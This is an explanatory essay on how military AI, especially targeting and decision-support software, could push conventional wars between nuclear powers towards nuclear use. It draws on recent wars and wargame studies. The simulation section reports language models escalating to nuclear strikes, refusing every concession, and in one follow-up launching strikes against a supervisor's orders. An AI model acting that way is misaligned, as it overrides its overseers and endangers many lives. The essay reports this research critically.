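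An attacker would need to do more than locate launchers to destroy them. It would have to track many at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they drove away, while the owner tried to hide them. At sea, underwater drones are small, have little power and struggle to communicate, and better algorithms would not recharge their batteries or help radio signals travel through seawater. Even a chokepoint would need a great many sensors. The *Texas National Security Review* article acknowledges, however, that the danger would grow if AI and these related technologies advanced faster than most experts had assumed.

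Charles Glaser's *The End of MAD?* (2025) examines whether new technology will end nuclear powers' ability to retaliate. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite its judgement that key parts of technologically advanced states' second-strike forces will probably survive in the near term. Large and varied arsenals should remain fairly secure, while small ones, such as those of North Korea, Pakistan and India, may become more vulnerable.

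The more mobile launchers a country has, the harder it is for an attacker to destroy them all. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. If the opponent has 10 launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 per cent. If the opponent has 100, the chance is about 0.003 per cent, and on average 10 launchers survive. The calculation assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. Having more launchers would give much less protection if the attacker had broken into a radio network that all of them used.

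Glaser's reply is more reassuring about the actual balance than about how a frightened government would behave, because even a mistaken fear can be dangerous. But governments can also respond to fear more calmly by building more launchers or decoys, and AI might help them hide what they have. CNAS accordingly treats the balance between AI-assisted offence and defence as one factor in how large the risk is. Kroenig and Massa's objection also applies here, because a government that expects to lose its missiles has better options than firing them. The argument that fear could lead to escalation is most convincing for a small nuclear power at war with a much stronger one, and least convincing for Russia and the United States.

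### Targets proposed faster than people can check them

Targeting software could also lead a military to destroy nuclear weapons by mistake. Most of the premises behind this concern come from Chernavskikh and Palayer. Some missiles, such as Russia's Iskander, can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. AI is automating parts of intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. People who fully understand a system may still be unable to check its output properly, because they have too little time or the data are too complex. Combined with pre-launch ambiguity, these premises imply that faster targeting could lead a military to fire more weapons at launchers that nobody has carefully identified.

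How much this matters depends on speed and accuracy, which have opposite effects. In another invented case, a country has 100 missile launchers that look much alike, 80 with conventional warheads and 20 with nuclear ones. Its opponent wants to destroy only the conventional launchers and identifies them with a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. The classifier is right 90 per cent of the time about both kinds. Of the 74 launchers it labels conventional, 72 are conventional and 2 are nuclear.

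If the opponent strikes 10 of the 74 at random, the chance of missing both nuclear launchers is (64 × 63) ÷ (74 × 73), or about 75 per cent. It therefore has a 25 per cent chance of hitting at least one. If it strikes 30, the chance rises to 65 per cent. The expected number of nuclear launchers hit, meaning the average over many such campaigns, looks like this:

| Accuracy of the classifier | 10 strikes | 30 strikes | Strikes on every launcher labelled conventional |
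|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.27 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 99 per cent | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

Striking every launcher that a 99 per cent accurate classifier labels conventional is safer than striking just 10 chosen with the less accurate program. A faster tempo raises the risk, but in this example greater accuracy lowers it by more. A military that became both faster and much more accurate by adopting AI would therefore hit fewer nuclear launchers than before.

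Human review also changes the result. If reviewers with enough time caught half the nuclear launchers on the target list, ten reviewed strikes using the 90 per cent classifier would hit 0.14 nuclear launchers on average. Thirty unreviewed strikes using the same classifier would hit 0.81, about six times as many, because there would be three times as many strikes and no review to halve the number of launchers hit.

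Accuracy may be hard to achieve or even to measure. Camera images show the launcher but not the warhead, and if the crew can swap warheads, as with the DF-26, a correct label may be out of date before the attack arrives. Errors may also come in groups, because a new kind of camouflage or a vehicle missing from the training data could make the classifier mislabel a whole unit at once. The opponent has good reason to look for such tricks, and peacetime test results would be little help in predicting these errors.

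A dual-use radar or command post serves both nuclear and conventional forces, so identifying targets more accurately does not protect it. A program that ranks targets by their value to the conventional campaign might put such a site near the top of the list, which would make what Acton calls incidental attacks more likely. Someone has to specify the site's nuclear role in the program or notice it during review.

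Hitting a nuclear launcher would not necessarily start a nuclear war. The owner might accept that it was a mistake, particularly if the attacker said so quickly and stopped attacking. The example measures how often a campaign would create the kind of incident Acton worries about, but not how leaders would respond.

### Advice that leaves less time to think

A decision-support system is software that organises data, predicts events or recommends actions for a commander, who still makes the decision. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that such systems affect nuclear risk more by making it harder for people to exercise judgement than by removing them from decisions. Even a system that only displays information can push a commander towards an escalatory conclusion through its layout or wording.

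Speed is one part of the problem. Militaries want AI partly so that they can act faster than an opponent can respond, and the opponent then has to hurry too. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war within days may adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launch on warning. The *Texas National Security Review* article cites Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, more deliberate thought. People under time pressure rely more on intuitive judgement.

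Haste is more dangerous when a system is opaque, because a commander who cannot see why it recommends a strike cannot easily tell what it has left out. The missing detail might be that the target also serves nuclear forces, or that the opponent's troop movement is a routine exercise. Chernavskikh and Palayer are especially wary of predictions about intentions. These are harder to make than predictions of where a ballistic missile will land, which physics determines, because a government's resolve has to be inferred from its behaviour.

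There is good evidence that people trust automated advice too much, a tendency called automation bias. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse, missing events that it failed to point out and following its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other, entirely reliable information. In 2003, operators of the US Patriot air-defence system trusted it when it misidentified friendly aircraft as threats, with fatal results.

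In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack when his warning system showed American missiles on their way. Writers on AI often cite him to show the value of human doubt, but he was watching for a nuclear attack. A commander who receives a list of conventional targets has less reason to doubt it, because nothing on the screen suggests that the decision involves nuclear war.

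Militaries have reasons to avoid these errors. They want weapons that work and dislike giving up control over escalation, and they test equipment strictly. People also make fatal mistakes without AI when they are tired or angry. The *Texas National Security Review* article suggests that the danger may change over time. Users tend to trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. Training can shorten the first stage, and research cited in the article found more overconfidence among people who knew only a little about AI. But a war could begin during any of these stages, and militaries that keep replacing their software may have trouble reaching the last one.

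The effect also depends on how a country deploys and controls its nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States can launch on warning, so a mistaken belief about a conventional attack could quickly lead to an irreversible decision. According to Chernavskikh and Palayer, India and China typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which would give leaders more time to discover an error. Requiring several people to approve nuclear use would also help, provided they did not all rely on the same software.

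### How AI could lower the risk

AI could also reduce the danger in the launcher example, because human analysts mislabel targets too, as the CIA did in Cuba. If a program distinguished nuclear from conventional launchers better than analysts do, it would help a commander who wanted to spare the nuclear ones, but it would also help one who wanted to destroy them. Whether better identification is stabilising therefore depends on the attacker's aims and on whether the opponent believes what it hears about them.

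Better warning is another possible benefit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, lists greater confidence in warning among AI's opportunities and new routes to escalation among its risks (NTI, 2025). Software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more minutes to interpret it. It might also expose false alarms, but that would help only if leaders trusted the software. Training it would be difficult because there have been so few nuclear attacks that developers would have to use simulations.

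Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants the Pentagon to use AI to anticipate escalation. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines planners considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan. A model of Chinese decision-making might estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the estimate as one input among several, and people would still choose the targets.

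CNI is supposed to include this work, and few people in the debate would object to planners doing it better. The percentages are the weak point because planners would have no way to test them. Nobody has ever bombed a Chinese naval base in a war between nuclear powers, so there is no record to compare with a forecast of 12 per cent for nuclear use. Planners could easily give the number too much weight, and automation bias makes this more likely. A more modest system that warned them when a target shared a power supply with a nuclear command post would be easier to check and probably more useful.

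### What pledges of human control leave out

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that this was the first such agreement between the two countries. Two months earlier, about 60 countries had endorsed a similar non-binding pledge at a summit in Seoul on military AI, but China had not. The United States had gone somewhat further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use.

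These promises cover a leader's final decision to launch, but the dangers from conventional AI arise earlier. A president could keep complete control of the nuclear arsenal and still order a launch because an attack guided by targeting software had sunk the wrong submarine, or because the opponent had put its missiles on alert after losing several launchers. A human would make that decision, as the pledge requires, but in a situation that AI had helped to create. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that governments are unlikely to delegate launch decisions to machines, but that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war.

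After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement appears to include conventional war, which the Lima statement did not. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it will work. A strike on a single launcher may not count as a major action. More importantly, a human is already involved when a commander approves a recommendation in a few seconds, which is the situation that worries Chernavskikh and Palayer.

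Wider diplomacy has produced less. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on military AI, but the United States and China declined, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). SIPRI's 2026 yearbook reports that governments in long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons agree that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, but still disagree about whether new rules are necessary. Those talks concern weapons that act on their own, so they would do little about software that only proposes targets.

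Most of the proposed remedies are meant to make human involvement more than a formality. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest training standards for users of military AI and procedures for checking its output against several independent sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* calls for approval rules that become stricter as the risk rises, independent review, auditable records and tests of how people actually use the software. Such rules could let a commander approve a strike on an ammunition truck quickly but require a slower review for a missile launcher or an early-warning radar. This would also put into practice Acton's older proposal for a formal risk assessment before any strike on a dual-capable weapon. However, the review would take up time that militaries hope to save by using AI, and some launchers would escape during it.

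Other proposals would reduce the damage after something has gone wrong. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss how AI might contribute to escalation in general, including how to handle its errors. The *Texas National Security Review* article proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped the American and Soviet navies manage dangerous encounters at sea. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If a targeting program destroyed a nuclear launcher by mistake, the attacker could use such a channel to say so before the other side decided what the strike meant. The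 explanation would help only if the other side believed it, and some Chinese strategists might not.

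## What recent wars and simulations show

Three wars since 2024 bear on the argument about entanglement and AI, but each tests only part of it. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged Russian systems that serve nuclear forces. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days. The United States used AI to help choose thousands of targets in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. No nuclear power has yet used AI-assisted targeting in a large war against another. Researchers have tried to fill that gap with simulations, mostly by having language models play national leaders.

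### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and a few days later Ukraine attacked another near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Both radars belong to the network that would warn Moscow of a ballistic missile attack. A Ukrainian official said the radars also tracked Ukrainian drones and missiles. If so, these were incidental attacks in Acton's sense. American officials doubted that the radars had any role in the war and told Kyiv they were concerned about the strikes. No public evidence suggests that AI was important to the strikes.

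Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine, then in force, already allowed nuclear use after an attack on critical military sites if the damage would disrupt a nuclear response. Moscow took no known nuclear step. It may have thought that damage to one or two radars fell well short of that condition, or it may not have wanted to act on the doctrine.

Russia's new doctrine of November 2024 kept the condition and widened other conditions. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) points out that the doctrine covers aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear-armed one. That closely describes Ukraine's position, and the doctrine's emphasis on air attack fits Ukraine's methods.

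Ukraine tested the new wording on 1 June 2025 with Operation Spider's Web, sending 117 drones against airfields across Russia. It appears to have aimed to destroy the long-range aircraft that had been firing cruise missiles at Ukraine. But according to Wan, an estimated 10 to 13 of the bombers it disabled could also carry nuclear weapons. AI had a documented but limited role. Ukraine's security service said that operators controlled the drones remotely, and that AI guided some of them along a planned route when they lost their signal. This role differs from that of software that proposes targets to a busy staff, because Ukrainian planners had chosen the airfields long before.

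Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but officials did not join them. Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones.

Spider's Web supports the premise that conventional weapons can reach nuclear forces cheaply. Wan cites an estimate of $7 billion in damage from drones that reportedly cost at most a few thousand dollars each. The attack also counts against the idea that a government that loses part of its nuclear force will soon use the rest, and Kroenig and Massa could fairly add it to their list of cases. However, bombers are probably the part of its arsenal that Russia needs least, and it still had its submarines and land-based missiles.

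The radar strikes are closer to Acton's main concern, but they were a weak test of misinterpreted warning. Russia kept its other radars, and Ukraine, unlike the United States, had no nuclear missiles to send through the gap in coverage. After the bomber raid, Moscow also had to consider whether Western governments had helped and whether Kyiv had meant to weaken Russia's nuclear forces. Ukraine reportedly told no one beforehand, including Washington. Moscow might have responded differently if it had reached a different conclusion on either question.

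### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan comes closer to the theory in one respect, because both sides had nuclear weapons. After a terrorist attack in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April 2025, India attacked what it said were terrorist bases in Pakistan. Within days the conflict escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls it a rare case of conventional conflict between nuclear powers.

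On 10 May India hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body responsible for those weapons, but the defence minister then denied that anyone had scheduled one. The two countries agreed a ceasefire the same day.

The base had a conventional role, so the problem was shared location. India could have chosen it for ordinary military reasons, and Pakistan's leaders could still have read the choice as a warning about their nuclear command. The announcement of the meeting suggests that conventional strikes can prompt a nuclear signal fairly quickly, though the ceasefire suggests that leaders can stop fighting after such a signal. Four days of fighting are too few to show which tendency is stronger, and neither side is known to have attacked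 the other's nuclear weapons or early-warning systems.

The best-documented use of AI was in propaganda. Wan writes that mainstream broadcasters in both countries carried AI-generated content about captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets, and that India's military put substantial resources into countering false stories. Rumours also spread that India had bombed a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, which India denied. It is unclear whether AI contributed to that rumour, but a convincing fake video could help spread one like it. Even if no military used AI to choose targets, a government could believe it had lost nuclear weapons when nobody had fired at them. Its officers could check the site, but its leaders might face public demands for retaliation before they had an answer.

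### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The American air campaign that began on 28 February 2026 is the best evidence so far of how AI affects the speed and scale of targeting. The US military relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted communications on one map. It marks possible targets, suggests units and weapons to strike them, and lets a user order the strike from the same screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which it says is ten times what was possible before Maven.

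Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military had used Maven to strike "13,000 targets in 38 days", according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). Evidence for the role of language models comes partly from anonymous sources, who told the Washington Post that Maven, working with Anthropic's model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. DefenseScoop reported that Adm. Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot.

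The war shows what such a campaign would consist of, but not how a nuclear power would respond, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites White House figures that more than 2,000 of the 13,000 targets were command-and-control sites. If 1 per cent of such sites in a nuclear power also served nuclear forces, a campaign of the same size would hit 20 of them in under six weeks, and each strike could become an incidental attack. The 1 per cent is invented, and it may be too low for a country with heavily entangled systems.

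How carefully people can check targets at this pace depends on how many people are checking. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. If 20 people each worked an eight-hour shift on 340 targets, they could spend about 28 minutes on each. With 1,000 targets they would have less than 10 minutes. Central Command presumably had far more than 20 people, and its staff had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. But a military that used the software mainly to cut staff could leave too little time to check each target carefully.

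One strike on the first day shows how an error can go uncorrected. It hit a primary school in Minab that had once been part of a military base, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system that did not connect to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information about possible targets, but Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. These details come from American media accounts of a Pentagon investigation, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

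How much AI contributed to the Minab strike is still in dispute. In March officials told the New York Times that human error was the likely cause, but by September accounts of the investigation listed excessive reliance on AI alongside bad intelligence and old images. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

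On any of these accounts, somebody in the US government knew what the building was and the people approving the strike did not. The same could happen with a radar whose nuclear role one analyst has recorded in a database that the targeting staff never see. A faster system gives them less reason to check, particularly if they assume that the software has already done so. Minab is therefore good evidence for the concern about unchecked targets, even if AI contributed little to the strike. People also bombed the wrong buildings before AI, and one disaster among 13,000 targets is not enough to tell whether the overall error rate rose or fell.

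The military also used AI for work other than targeting. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, specialists built about 33 applications in two weeks. One summarized the previous day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a task that had taken four or five people hours, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Another picked out the diplomatic cables likely to affect the command's work. These tools are useful and mostly harmless, but a commander who reads only the summary depends on the software to include everything important.

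Speed did not bring a quick end to the war either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This should discourage planners who hope that fast targeting will finish a regional war before the enemy seriously considers nuclear weapons.

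### Why the absence of nuclear use proves little

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of these wars, which extends the record that Bahney and Péczeli and the sceptics cite. That record is reassuring, but less so than it seems.

The record is too short to rule out a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use in each of the radar strikes, the bomber raid and the India-Pakistan fighting, though few analysts would put the risk of the radar strikes anywhere near that high. If the three risks were independent, the chance of getting through all of them without nuclear use would still have been 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. It would take 29 such episodes in a row for that chance to fall below 5 per cent. The record does count against more extreme claims, because if each episode had carried a 50 per cent risk, the chance of getting through all three would have been 12.5 per cent.

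The episodes also differ from the scenarios that worry Acton most, and Russia might not show the same restraint if the United States attacked its radars. Governments may have avoided the most dangerous targets because they understood the danger. If so, the absence of nuclear use reflects their caution and is not a reason to be less cautious. Outsiders don't see every alert or private threat, so some of these episodes may have come closer to nuclear use than is publicly known.

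### Language models in simulated crises

There have been only a handful of real nuclear crises, but simulations can produce hundreds. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which is now mainly of historical interest. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. In each game, a single model controlled eight invented nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. The nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

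All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took nuclear action. In games that began without an incident, about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, an average of 1.2 per game, compared with about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and warned that the details of their prompts probably affected the results. A 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

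Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three more capable models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model led a state 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself, and this is how often it reached each level:

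| Model | Nuclear threats or alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear threats or issued alerts in 95 per cent of games, but this figure is not the rate of nuclear use. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

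Payne also built in accidents by having the program occasionally replace a player's move with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents, although it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. This resembles accidental escalation more than the inadvertent escalation that worries Acton.

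In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on a single decision, whether to attack an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt said that the country's leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version. Claude Sonnet 4.6, advising a country that was already winning, recommended one in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. Because the opponent could not retaliate, the game leaves out deterrence.

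The largest of these studies had much less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, repeated each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, 8 to 22 per cent of the time depending on the model. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may be sound strategy, since countries have different doctrines.

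GPT-5.2 took part in these three 2026 studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games, recommended a launch almost every time in Touchent's, and almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios. The design of the exercise strongly affects the results. A game with a winner rewards risks that a real government might refuse, and a multiple-choice question has no opponent to retaliate. None of these percentages therefore estimates how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

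The more useful result for military staffs may be that the models' advice was inconsistent, which an officer who asked only once could not detect. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five answers to an identical question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Even a perfectly realistic game of this kind would not answer the question about conventional AI, because the model plays a head of state deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Maven marks vehicles, ranks targets and drafts plans for people who report to others. Perry World House argues that AI's military consequences "run through organizations" more than through the abilities of any one model. The error at Minab, for example, could not have occurred in a simulation that lacked staff, a target list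 and a disconnected database.

### Experiments with people

Comparisons between models and people suggest some caution about substituting one for the other. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than the models they tested. Jensen and colleagues report that Max Lamparth and colleagues found models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues' own benchmark has no human answers for comparison.

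*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes the human wargame most relevant to entanglement, a crisis game about cyber operations with 580 players. The researchers varied whether a team could hack the other side's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not lead players to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively, but teams that trusted their own cyber weapons were more inclined to attack the opponent's nuclear forces. The first finding fits Kroenig and Massa's doubts about "use it or lose it", and the second supports Chernavskikh and Palayer's worry that better tools make the attacker bolder. However, the players knew they were in a game and had no AI advice.

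Other experiments concern automation of the nuclear launch itself. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a survey of British members of parliament and the public in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any NATO country that comes to Estonia's aid. The researchers tested whether automating the launch would make the threat more believable, and concluded that the danger was worth taking seriously. This is a different problem from a commander approving a conventional strike because a program recommended it. Few published experiments appear to vary both the AI advice and the nuclear role of the target.

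In Stockholm on 22 and 23 September 2025, SIPRI brought together diplomats and specialists in nuclear weapons, military AI and arms control, including people from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. They worked through three scenarios about AI's effect on nuclear escalation and discussed whether military AI creates new risks or worsens old ones. SIPRI did not describe the scenarios when it announced the event, but said it would use the discussions in a later publication on measures to reduce the risk.

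A workshop like this can reveal misreadings that planners in one country would never have thought of, because participants from the other country can explain how a move would look to them. It cannot show how often those misreadings would happen, because the organisers choose the scenarios and the guests, and a diplomat with two days to discuss an invented crisis is under much less pressure than a general with a few minutes to judge a real one.
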